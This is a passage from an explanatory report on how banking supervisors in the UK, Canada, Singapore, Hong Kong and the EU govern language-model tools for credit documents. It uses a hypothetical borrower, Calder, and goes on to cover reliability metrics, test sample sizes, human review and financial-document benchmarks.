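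Supervisors have since told banks where their practice falls short. *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025) contains the slides from two sessions the PRA held with 21 firms in October 2025. Some firms' policies gave every AI model at least a medium complexity rating, but their inventories listed the same models as low. Firms also often tested models on well-curated data and then used them on messier data, so the test results were too optimistic. In Calder's case, that would mean testing the tool on tidy digital filings and then using it on a scanned loan amendment with handwriting in the margin.

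The slides also contain a warning that popular tools for explaining a model's output, which estimate how much each input contributed, can rank inputs wrongly when the inputs are correlated. That finding comes from models with a fixed list of input variables. A 200-page filing has no such list, so the finding applies less directly to language models than the warning about clean data does. The PRA also suggested that six-month monitoring intervals may be too long for models that recalibrate themselves, and that banks should consider approving fallback models in advance.

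Banks broadly like this regime. The Bank of England (2026) reports that at three roundtables in late 2025, several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. But several thought traditional validation could not continue in its present form as generative AI spread. Such validation depends on understanding how a model's inputs lead to its outputs, which they no longer considered tenable for the most complex systems. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. Deputy governors Breeden and Woods told the Chancellor in an April 2026 letter that the Bank would hold the roundtables again that year.

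*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, have suggested that it matters more for someone to remain accountable overall than for a person to check each output. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one member of this industry group proposed that tracking a language model's reasoning could help firms assess its decisions. Liu and Liu's finding that a model can report a fact and still disregard it is a reason for caution about this proposal.

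### Canada's Guideline E-23

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies. Its 2017 guideline on model risk covered only deposit-taking institutions and, as the law firm DWW points out, only models that produce quantitative estimates. The new version of *Guideline E-23*, which OSFI released in September 2025, covers anything that "processes input data to generate results" using theoretical, empirical or judgmental assumptions or statistical techniques. This definition names AI and machine learning, and the memo tool, the extraction tool and the search component that picks passages all count as models under it. The guideline also applies to insurers and to the Canadian branches of foreign banks, both of which SS1/23 leaves out.

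Such a wide definition could create excessive paperwork for a bank. To limit this, OSFI asks institutions to identify all their models but to apply full governance only to those whose risk is more than negligible. A tool that summarises news for a staff bulletin could qualify for an exemption, which the bank would have to approve and track.

The rating reflects inherent risk, the risk before any controls. OSFI does not expect the risk that remains after controls to drive how a bank governs a model. Calder's bank therefore could not apply lighter governance to the memo tool just because a credit officer reads every memo. It could give some weight to the fact that the tool only drafts, because autonomy is a factor in the rating. The OCC's framework is more lenient because it counts human oversight in the classification.

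People independent of the developers then review the model's conceptual soundness and performance when it is new, when it changes, when it breaches a performance threshold, when its data change significantly, and otherwise on a schedule that depends on the rating. OSFI also expects monitoring to track changes in "external dependencies (for example, version updates)". For each model with more than negligible risk, the inventory must record the version in use, the approved uses, the known limitations and the date of the next review. A bank cannot keep the version field accurate if its vendor changes the underlying model without telling it, so in practice the bank needs a notice clause in the contract to follow the guideline.

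OSFI holds vendor models to the same standard as models a bank builds itself. The bank rates each vendor model individually, reviews the outside platforms and components that went into it, and manages the supplier under a separate guideline on third-party risk. OSFI also wants institutions to keep a retired model for a while as a benchmark or fallback. This is hard to do with a vendor's language model, because the vendor holds the model and may switch it off.

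The guideline is otherwise permissive. OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline prohibits no modelling technique, and a bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if the bank has compensating safeguards or can justify the use. How much explanation OSFI requires depends on the model's purpose, its level of autonomy and its effect on customers. Neither the guideline nor SS1/23 contains an accuracy figure.

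### Singapore and Hong Kong

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued its guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, and firms may adapt their approach to their own risk profile, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert confirms that they cover generative AI and AI agents, so a bank in Singapore does not have to decide whether a memo counts as an estimate to know whether the guidelines apply.

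MAS guidelines are not law and departing from them is not an offence, but an institution's record of following them can affect how MAS assesses its risk. According to Linklaters' *Singapore*, the November 2025 proposal gave firms a single 12-month transition period. The final version has two stages. Digital Policy Alert gives October 2027 as the date for oversight and risk-management systems, and October 2028 for controls over the AI life cycle and for staff capability. MAS's consultation paper placed evaluation, testing, monitoring and the handling of changes among the life-cycle controls. If the final text keeps that grouping, a bank will need an accountable owner for its memo tool a year before it needs the tool's test results.

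The consultation paper also proposed that firms judge each use by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it. Reliance is a useful addition for document work, where a team that reads the 10-K before consulting the memo relies on the tool much less than one that reads only the memo.

MAS holds institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The word "operate" extends this beyond the usual vendor model. For example, an insurer would seem to be accountable for a language model that an outside firm uses to summarise the insurer's claims files. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agentic AI, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines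 for Singapore’s financial sector*.

Singapore has also published more practical help than most. In March 2026, MAS and a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms completed a toolkit for traditional, generative and agentic AI (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit*, 2026). It includes a handbook with case studies from consortium members. Four days later, the country's banking association published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI (Rajah & Tann Asia, *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*). The toolkit and the association's handbook are advisory.

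Two supervisors share responsibility for the subject in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, issued a circular in August 2024 on protecting consumers when banks use generative AI in dealings with customers. An internal memo about Calder is not a dealing with a customer, so the bank would instead look to the HKMA's 2019 general principles on AI. In them, the HKMA asks for rigorous validation, continuing monitoring, an audit trail and proper oversight of vendors.

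The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which supervises brokers and asset managers, issued a circular specifically on language models in November 2024. The circular covers licensed firms that use these models in regulated activities, whether they built, rented or downloaded them. The SFC regards investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses. For these, the firm has to validate and monitor the model, have a person check the output for factual accuracy before a client sees it, test how the output responds to differently worded prompts, and tell clients about the AI. If the model comes from an outside provider, the firm also has to examine how that provider manages model risk.

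So if the bank's securities arm used the same model to write a research note on Calder's bonds, the note would be a high-risk use, but the credit memo would not be covered. The prompt test is unusually concrete for a supervisory text. It addresses the risk that two analysts who phrase the same request differently may otherwise get different recommendations.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is binding law in every member state. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A language model that reads documents meets this definition, but most of the Act's heavier duties depend on what the system is for.

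The Act's list of high-risk uses has two entries specific to finance. One is evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons or setting their credit scores, except to detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for natural persons in life and health insurance. Natural persons are human beings, not companies, so a system that reviews Calder's 10-K for a $150 million loan is normally not high-risk, but a system that assesses a nurse's application for a €5,000 loan is. The Act classifies uses by the harm they could do to people's safety and rights, whereas a bank that ranked these two systems by potential loss would put the one reviewing Calder's 10-K first.

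Some business lending is borderline because the borrower or guarantor is a natural person, such as a sole trader or a director who guarantees the company's debts. If the memo tool assesses the director's personal finances, the bank is arguably evaluating a person's creditworthiness. The Act has an exception for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk, which might cover copying an income figure from a payslip into a form. The exception does not apply when the system profiles people, for example by using personal data to evaluate their economic situation.

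The EU AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a high-risk system, who develops it or puts it into service under its own name, and on the deployer, who uses it. The provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of any data it trains the system on, document and log the system's operation, and make human oversight possible. It also has to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't specify a minimum level, but it directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, so public tests may one day have a more formal role in Europe than in American guidance.

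The deployer has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. For the two financial uses, it also has to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it starts using the system. Banks can meet some of the duties on quality management and monitoring through the internal governance that financial law already requires.

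A bank can unintentionally become a provider by changing a system's purpose from one that is not high-risk to one that is. If the Frankfurt office began running sole traders' loan applications through the corporate memo tool, model-risk staff would call this use beyond the validated purpose. The bank could also take on all of a provider's duties under the Act. The company that developed the underlying language model has separate duties, in force since August 2025, which include giving technical information to firms that build on the model.

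The first high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A later date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI inside regulated products such as machinery, which has little to do with banking.

A corporate memo tool outside the high-risk category must still satisfy other European rules and guidelines. Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination, banks that use automated models in credit decisions should understand them and keep monitoring the quality of their output. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, sets binding rules for contracts with technology suppliers, including a requirement for exit plans for services that support critical functions.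 When the Banking Authority compared the AI Act with banking law in November 2025, it found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority went further for its own sector, publishing an opinion in August 2025 that explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. The authority asks insurers for record-keeping, explanation and human oversight in proportion to the risk, and holds them responsible for systems they buy as well as those they build. Insurers that use a language model to summarise claims therefore have European guidance that roughly fits their situation.

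### One system in four cities

Suppose Calder's bank uses the same memo tool in London, Toronto, Singapore and Frankfurt. The requirements in London depend first on the bank's legal form there. A subsidiary with its own capital models would need a tier for the tool, a senior manager accountable for the framework, an independent review, and test results from its own loan files. SS1/23 does not apply to a branch, even if the loan, the tool and the analysts are the same.

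In Toronto, the bank has until May 2027 to rate the tool, enter it in the inventory and have it reviewed, and branches are not exempt. In Singapore, the supervisor would ask from October 2027 who is accountable for the tool and how the bank rated its risk, and the life-cycle controls would follow a year later. In Frankfurt, the most important document would be a reasoned explanation of why the tool is not high-risk. The bank would also need a barrier that stops staff from using the tool on individuals, and its supplier contract would have to satisfy the rules on operational resilience.

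The bank could use one file for most of these purposes. If it kept an inventory with the information OSFI wants and tested the tool as the PRA describes, it would have much of the evidence Singapore's supervisor is likely to ask for and a good part of what European banking guidelines expect. It would still need the legal classification for Frankfurt, because test results don't affect whether the Act lists a use.

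None of the regimes seems to require what another forbids, but they can rate the same tool differently. The memo tool could be high-tier in London because of the size of the loans, yet outside the high-risk category in Frankfurt because the borrower is a company. Human review might lower its classification under the OCC's framework but should not determine its rating in Toronto. A group that wants a single global rating for each tool will have to use the strictest one; otherwise it will have to keep several.

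Moving data may be the harder problem. Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables said that differences between the British, American and European approaches raise their costs and stop them from extending AI uses across borders. They said new rules on where data must stay could do the same. A central validation team would want loan files from all four cities in one test set, and such rules might prevent some of the files from leaving the country they are in. Participants also found contract talks with AI suppliers slow, because suppliers vary in how well they know the rules regulated firms must follow. Several suggested that the Bank bring firms and suppliers together to agree on minimum standards.

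None of SS1/23, Guideline E-23 and the AI Act specifies how many documents a test should include or how long they should be. Nor do they specifically require a test of whether a fact the model found influenced its recommendation. A memo that ignores the $12 million settlement would also pass the SFC's check for factual accuracy. The PRA's sensitivity analysis comes closest to testing for influence. A validator could remove the settlement from Calder's 10-K, run the tool again and see whether the recommendation changes, but the bank would have to devise that test itself.

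## How reliability is defined and calculated for document work

Supervisors leave the accuracy threshold to the institution, so each bank has to decide what counts as an error, which documents the threshold covers, and how much evidence is enough. Following software engineering, Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, defines reliability as the probability that a service will do what its users require, without failure, during future use under stated conditions. Those conditions include the mix of work, which engineers call the operational profile, so two banks with different mixes can see different error rates from the same model.

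### Six properties

Payzun and colleagues advise institutions to define what counts as correct, incomplete and unsafe output for each use before choosing a metric. For document work, "reliable" covers at least six properties, and a system can have all but one of them.

| Property | What to measure | How Calder's memo could fail on it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of the values given that are right | The memo gives last year's debt and cites the page where that figure appears |
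| Completeness | Share of the required items that the output contains | Every statement is right, but the $12 million settlement is missing |
| Grounding | Share of statements that the supplied documents support | The memo correctly names Calder's largest customer, which no document in the file mentions |
| Repeatability | Agreement between identical runs | Two runs produce accurate memos, one for renewal and one against |
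| Robustness to wording | Change in results when only the wording of the request changes | "Should we renew?" and "Is there a reason not to renew?" reliably get opposite answers |
| Knowing when not to answer | Share of unanswerable questions that the system declines, alongside the share of answerable ones it answers | The file holds two unsigned amendments with different debt limits, and the memo presents one as the limit |

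In extraction, precision usually measures correctness and recall measures completeness. Precision is the number of correct values divided by the number the model gave, and recall is the number of correct values divided by the number it should have given. A model that fills in 20 of 31 figures and gets 19 right has a precision of 95% and a recall of 61%. Both depend on how close a value must be to the reference to count as correct. Moslonka and colleagues accept a value within 0.05%, so for Calder's debt of $290 million they would accept an error of up to $145,000. A memo counts as complete if it mentions the settlement, even if the settlement doesn't affect the recommendation.

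Grounding can be measured by checking every sentence of a memo against its source, but this is slow. *Method for Aggregating Unstructured Data Using Large Language Models* gives a faster measure for extraction, the percentage of documents in which the system filled in a field that the document does not contain.

**Repeatability.** Language models can give different answers to the same request even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove random choice. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) attributes this to tiny rounding differences and to how servers group requests. It measures repeatability with pass^k, which counts a test case as passed only if all k repeated runs succeed.

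Suppose two systems are both right 90% of the time. System A is right in nine runs out of ten on every document, while System B is always right on 90% of documents and always wrong on the rest. If passing means being right on all five of five runs, A passes on 59% of documents (0.9⁵) and B on 90%. B is also easier to manage, because testing can identify the kinds of document it gets wrong and the bank can have a person handle those, whereas A could get any document wrong.

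*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. It uses a related formula, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. System A scores 0.64 and System B scores 1. A system that is wrong every time also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside an accuracy figure.

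**Robustness to wording.** Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on reworded requests by accuracy on the originals, and cap the result at 1. If rewording lowers accuracy from 90% to 81%, the score is 0.9. The ratio doesn't detect changes that cancel out. If a new wording makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the score is still 1.

*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), by Garcia-Lorite and Merino of the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, describes a method that avoids that problem for a single task. The method runs each wording many times and compares how often each answer occurs. One of its measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two wordings' answer frequencies. If one wording produces "renew" in 90 runs out of 100 and another in 70, with "refuse" in the rest,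 the distance is 0.2. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on a vendor model, but it does not show which wording gives the better answer.

**Knowing when not to answer.** According to Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a system that recognises missing evidence and refers the case to a person has worked properly. Banks often want to use a confidence score to decide which cases to refer. The score must be calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time, and it must discriminate, meaning that right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. A tool that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score does not help a credit officer choose which memos to check.

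Systems with similar accuracy can require different amounts of staff time to reach the same reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

### From single figures to whole reports

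Vendors usually quote accuracy per figure, but a credit officer needs the whole report to be right. In the LEDGER benchmark, a system must provide up to 31 figures per annual report. If each figure has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 31 are right is 0.99³¹, or about 73%. To get 99% of such reports fully right, the system would need to be right on about 99.97% of figures, which is about one error in every 3,100.

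The effect is much larger at lower accuracy. The best model in the test by Moslonka and colleagues scored 91.4% on individual figures. If errors were independent, only about 6% of reports would be fully correct at that rate.

Errors in documents are seldom independent, however. One shifted column can spoil a whole table. The number of affected reports then depends on how the errors cluster, even if the accuracy per figure stays at 99%. In 1,000 reports with 31 figures each, 310 figures would be wrong:

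| How the 310 errors fall | Reports with an error | Reports fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in one report | 310 | 69% |
| Independently | 268 | 73% |
| Ten at a time | 31 | 97% |
| All 31 figures in a report at once | 10 | 99% |

The share of error-free reports is therefore close to its lowest when errors are independent. Clustered errors affect fewer reports but damage each one more, and one fix can remove many of them. For example, the score of the model that kept getting the scale wrong in the same test rose from 15.0% to 65.5% on the harder task of extracting all the figures at once, because a fixed output format suppressed the error.

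Dependence between components lowers reliability when one is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose a model misses 10% of covenant breaches and the bank adds a second model that also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, only 1% of breaches get past both models. If they tend to miss the same breaches, as many as 10% could get past both. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence of independence. They cite experiments in which several agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so a second pass by the same model is a weak check.

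### How many test cases a claim needs

If a vendor reports that its tool made no errors in testing, how strongly this supports a low error rate depends on the number of cases tested. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n error-free cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1%, this chance falls below 5% at 299 cases, as Kaur (2026) calculates for safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A bank that sees about 300 error-free cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 error-free cases. The "rule of three" approximates this calculation: n error-free cases support an error rate below 3/n.

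With one error in 300 cases, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and the bank would need roughly 475 cases with no more than that one error to get back to 1%. In practice, labour limits how many cases the bank can check. If an expert needs half an hour to check a file, 3,000 files take 1,500 hours, most of a working year for one person.

A score of 90% on a 150-question test has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 150), or 2.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about five points either way. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 95%, so a score of 93% for another model on the same number of questions is only weak evidence that it is better. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many questions.

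That interval is for accuracy on all questions of the same kind, of which the 150 are a sample. *New Report*, released by the American standards agency NIST in February 2026, calls this "generalized accuracy" and distinguishes it from accuracy on the fixed set of benchmark questions. The generalized figure has a wider interval because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. A bank nearly always wants the generalized figure because it will use the model on loan files that are not in the benchmark.

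Clustering of errors also reduces the evidence a sample provides. Suppose a bank checks 31 figures in each of 100 reports and finds no errors. If errors are independent, the 3,100 clean figures support an error rate below about 0.1%. If errors always affect every figure in a report, the bank has effectively observed only 100 cases, and the limit rises to about 3%. For cases in between, statisticians divide the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of figures per report and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same report. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,100 figures provide as much evidence as about 194 independent ones.

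The choice of test cases matters as much as how many there are. Zhao separates testing that looks for faults, which deliberately uses difficult cases, from testing that estimates how often the system will fail in ordinary use. The two can give very different failure rates. Suppose 2% of a bank's files contain a covenant breach, and its tool fails on 10% of those and on 1% of all others. The tool fails on about 1.2% of files in ordinary use, but on 5.5% of a test set in which half the files contain a breach.

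Both figures are correct, and a bank can calculate the first from the second by weighting each group by its share of real work. This lets the bank test many rare files without overstating the overall error rate. With a random sample, it would have to draw about 15,000 files to find 300 breaches.

### What human review removes

Most banks have a person check the output, so what matters in the end is the error that survives the check. To a first approximation, it equals the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss. If 5% of memos contain an error and reviewers miss 20% of those, 1% of approved memos are still wrong. (Reviewers sometimes also "correct" something that was right, which adds to the total.)

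A better model should reduce the share of memos that still contain errors after review, but perhaps by less than the bank expects. If 5% of memos are faulty and reviewers miss 20% of those, 1% of all memos are still faulty after review. If a better model lowers the initial error rate to 1% and reviewers still miss 20%, the remaining share falls to 0.2%. But reviewers who find fewer faulty memos may read less carefully. If they miss 50% instead, the remaining share is 0.5%, which is only half the original 1% even though the model makes one-fifth as many errors.

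*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research that gives good reason to expect some such rise. People watching for a rare signal are more likely to miss it as it becomes rarer and as the watch gets longer. Watching for a signal differs from reading a credit memo, so the research supports the direction of the effect but not the 50% in the example. A bank can estimate its own figure by planting errors in drafts and counting how many of them reviewers catch. If it plants many more errors than normally occur, though, reviewers will probably catch a larger share than they would in normal work.

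#### Over-reliance on the output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. A person commits an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as a recommendation to renew Calder's loan, and an error of omission by overlooking a problem the system did not flag, such as a settlement missing from the memo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

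Language models make the problem worse in one respect, because their mistakes look like good work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A wrong memo about Calder would probably be fluent and include citations. Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide. In a controlled study described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible symptom. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

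People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked AI output less when they were in a hurry or the stakes seemed low, and some accounts suggested they did not always notice. This evidence comes from medicine, programming and general office work. It makes over-reliance among credit officers likely but does not measure it.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on a system's advice if they have to reach their own decision before they see it. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is much easier than doing the task. That is true of only some parts of a memo. A page reference lets a reviewer confirm the 3.0 limit in seconds, but to confirm that the memo has left out nothing important, the reviewer has to read the 10-K, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

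*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) reports that recent models had considerable difficulty finding errors in financial documents, which is a concern for a bank that wants to use a second model as the reviewer. Finding the hardest type of error the benchmark defines requires comparing distant passages. For example, a claim about growth in passenger numbers may contradict a table elsewhere in the document.

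#### How often people get it wrong

A fair standard would compare the tool with the people who did the job before. Published error rates for credit analysts are scarce, and many studies report only how often two people agree. Those studies can still be used to calculate a minimum error rate. When two people answer a yes-or-no question differently, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement.

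In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged 60 outputs of a language-model application and agreed on 83.3%. At least one of them was wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate was at least 8%. The 83.3% also overstates their reliability, because both gave one verdict much more often than the other and would often have agreed by chance. Their kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.359, which implies that they would have agreed on about 74% of outputs by chance.

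People do better on a more mechanical task. When Moslonka and colleagues had three people grade each of 273 converted tables, all three agreed on 87.2% of them, and pairs of graders agreed 91.3% of the time. By the same reasoning, the average grader was wrong or unsure on at least 4% of tables.

Humans and models also make different mistakes. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared them on extracting data from ultrasound reports. The human rarely misread a report but often broke the data-entry rules, for example by failing to split a three-dimensional measurement across three fields. The model got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right but did worse on text and categories. Ultrasound reports differ greatly from credit agreements, so a bank would learn more by giving two of its own analysts the same 50 loan files. If it demands 99% accuracy from a model without knowing how often its analysts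 err, it may reject one that is better than its current process.

### Weighting errors by consequence

A rounding difference, a figure from the wrong reporting period and a missed covenant breach each count as one error in an accuracy score. A bank would hardly notice the rounding difference but could lose a large part of a loan through the missed breach. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest calculating an expected loss by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its cost and adding up the results.

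In the following example both the costs and the error counts are invented. A missed breach costs $1.5 million, or 1% of Calder's loan.

| Error | Cost of each | System C, per 1,000 memos | System D, per 1,000 memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding difference | $50 | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong reporting period | $10,000 | 5 | 2 |
| Missed covenant breach | $1,500,000 | 1 | 2 |
| All errors | | 26 | 14 |
| Expected loss per memo | | $1,551 | $3,020 |

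System D makes about half as many errors as System C but has nearly twice the expected loss. In System C, the single missed breach accounts for 97% of the loss.

The weakness of this calculation is that the most expensive error is also the rarest, so its frequency is the hardest to estimate. If one system misses one breach in 1,000 memos and the other misses two, the difference could easily be chance. To compare them, a bank has to test both on a separate set of files with known breaches. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an average can hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

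A long list of fixed bugs is poor evidence that a tool has become more reliable, because reliability also depends on how often each fault causes a failure. Zhao cites a classic study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten in the same period.

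A simpler option is to decide in advance which fields are critical. *Method for Aggregating Unstructured Data Using Large Language Models* (2026) defines the critical error rate as the share of documents with an error in at least one critical field, such as an amount. This suits lending because one wrong debt figure can make a whole memo unreliable. However, the study used 45 financial documents, and even finding no critical errors in that sample would only support a rate below about 6%.

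### Materiality and internal control

Accountants have dealt with the same problem for decades under the name of materiality, a word that has a different meaning in model risk. A misstatement in a company's accounts is material if a reasonable person relying on them would probably consider it important.

Many accountants use a rule of thumb that a misstatement below 5% is immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts this as a first step but states that exclusive reliance on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". Small errors can be material if they turn a loss into a profit, hide a change in a trend, or affect whether the company complies with its loan covenants. The bulletin also calls on companies and auditors to consider errors individually and together, since several small ones can add up. It gives the SEC staff's interpretation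 and is not an SEC rule.

Calder shows why the covenant example is on the list. Its $12 million settlement is about 4% of its $290 million debt, so it would pass a 5% test, yet it is enough to push the ratio over the covenant limit. An accuracy score with a 5% tolerance would likewise count a debt figure that was wrong by $12 million as correct. The bulletin covers company accounts, not a bank's credit memos, but a bank could sensibly use the same approach and set a tighter tolerance for borrowers close to a limit.

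Accounting rules apply directly when a bank uses a language model to prepare its own accounts, for example to extract loan terms that feed into its provisions for bad loans. American law has required listed companies to keep internal accounting controls since the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. These controls must provide "reasonable assurance", since no practical system can guarantee accounts free of material misstatement, according to CAQ (2019), a guide from the Center for Audit Quality.

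The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of listed companies, defines a "material weakness" as a control deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going uncorrected (full definition quoted in CFGI's *CFO's Guide to Significant Deficiencies and Material Weaknesses*). A material weakness can exist even if no misstatement has occurred, so a year without known errors does not prove that a control over a language model is sound. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, auditors concentrate on the areas of highest risk and need not test a control whose failure could not reasonably lead to a material misstatement.

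The most detailed advice on generative AI comes from COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting and auditing organisations. Many companies use COSO's 2013 framework to design their controls. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) recommends treating AI outputs as claims that need validation. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* describes the 2026 publication as guidance, not an update to the 2013 framework.

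Under COSO's definition, management relies on an AI system when its output forms part of the evidence that a financial-reporting control works. If a system matches accounting entries to supporting documents, management relies on it when a manager approves them after looking only at the system's output, but not when the manager repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample and documents the review. By this test, a reviewer who signs off on extracted loan terms after seeing only those terms is still relying on the tool. A company that relies on an AI system should keep records of the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and show how it resolved exceptions.

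In one of COSO's case examples, a legal team used generative AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. Accuracy was high on clean PDFs but dropped sharply on scanned faxes. The team began sorting documents by type, sent faxes with low-confidence extractions to people, and required reviewers to confirm each extraction before anyone based a legal decision on it. Quarterly monitoring later showed that a vendor's update to the text-recognition software had made results worse, and the team reversed it within 24 hours.

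## What public benchmarks on financial documents measure

Few banks have thousands of checked loan files available, so a team choosing a language model will often start with public benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers that anyone can use to score and compare models. Two benchmarks on annual reports can measure quite different abilities, depending largely on how much of the report the model receives and who or what judges its answers.

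### How developers build a benchmark

Most benchmark developers start from EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings. *SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025) uses 45 filings from 29 companies, while *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,472 filings from 43 companies. Financial Touchstone, a benchmark from the University of St. Gallen, is more international. Its 2026 update, described in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, has 495 annual reports from companies listed in 22 countries. Loan contracts are harder to get, but listed companies have to file the important ones, and *KG-MuLQA* (Tatarinov, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 credit agreements from EDGAR.

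Three specialists in financial analysis wrote the 565 questions in SECQUE. Financial Touchstone uses the same six questions for every report, on revenue, revenue growth, cash flows, key financial metrics, business segments and legal form, for a total of 2,967. For Fin-RATE, Jiang and colleagues had a language model draft the questions, used two models to remove any with a doubtful answer, and checked the rest by hand until they had 7,500.

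Tatarinov and colleagues fully automated question writing. They marked the people, organisations, roles and addresses in each agreement, recorded the links between them, and used these to fill in templates such as "What position does [Person A] hold that [Person B] doesn't?" The method produced 20,139 questions with exact answers, but a credit officer seldom needs to know, for example, which job titles two signatories share.

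The reference answers come from people or from existing data. For LEDGER, Moslonka and colleagues took them where possible from XBRL, the machine-readable tags that companies attach to the figures they file with the SEC, and otherwise from commercial data services. They collected 118,048 figures for 4,999 reports, about 24 of the 31 target figures per report. Such data can include later restatements, in which case a model that correctly copies the figure from the original report is marked wrong.

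People also make mistakes when writing reference answers. A check of Financial Touchstone led to 82 corrected reference answers, of which 67 had been incomplete and 15 had contained claims that the source report did not support. The reviewers checked cases where the grader had marked a model wrong, so they would have missed any faulty reference answer that the models matched.

Grading is easy if the answer is a number or a choice. In Kensho's *Long-Document QA*, a set of 225 questions on documents of at least 100 pages, the model picks from listed options. For short text answers, some developers measure word overlap with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If the reference is "Vice President and Treasurer" and the model answers "Treasurer", its one word is right but three are missing, so the F1 score is 0.4. Word overlap means little for longer answers, and experts are too slow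 to grade thousands of them. Most developers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that compares each answer with the reference.

### One question from filing to score

One question in SECQUE is how NVIDIA's interest coverage ratio changed from 2023 to 2024. The ratio is the number of times a company's operating income covers its interest expense. The experts wrote the reference answer using figures from page 50 of NVIDIA's 10-K. The ratio was 16.1 in 2023 ($4,224 million in operating income divided by $262 million in interest expense) and 128.3 in 2024 ($32,972 million divided by $257 million).

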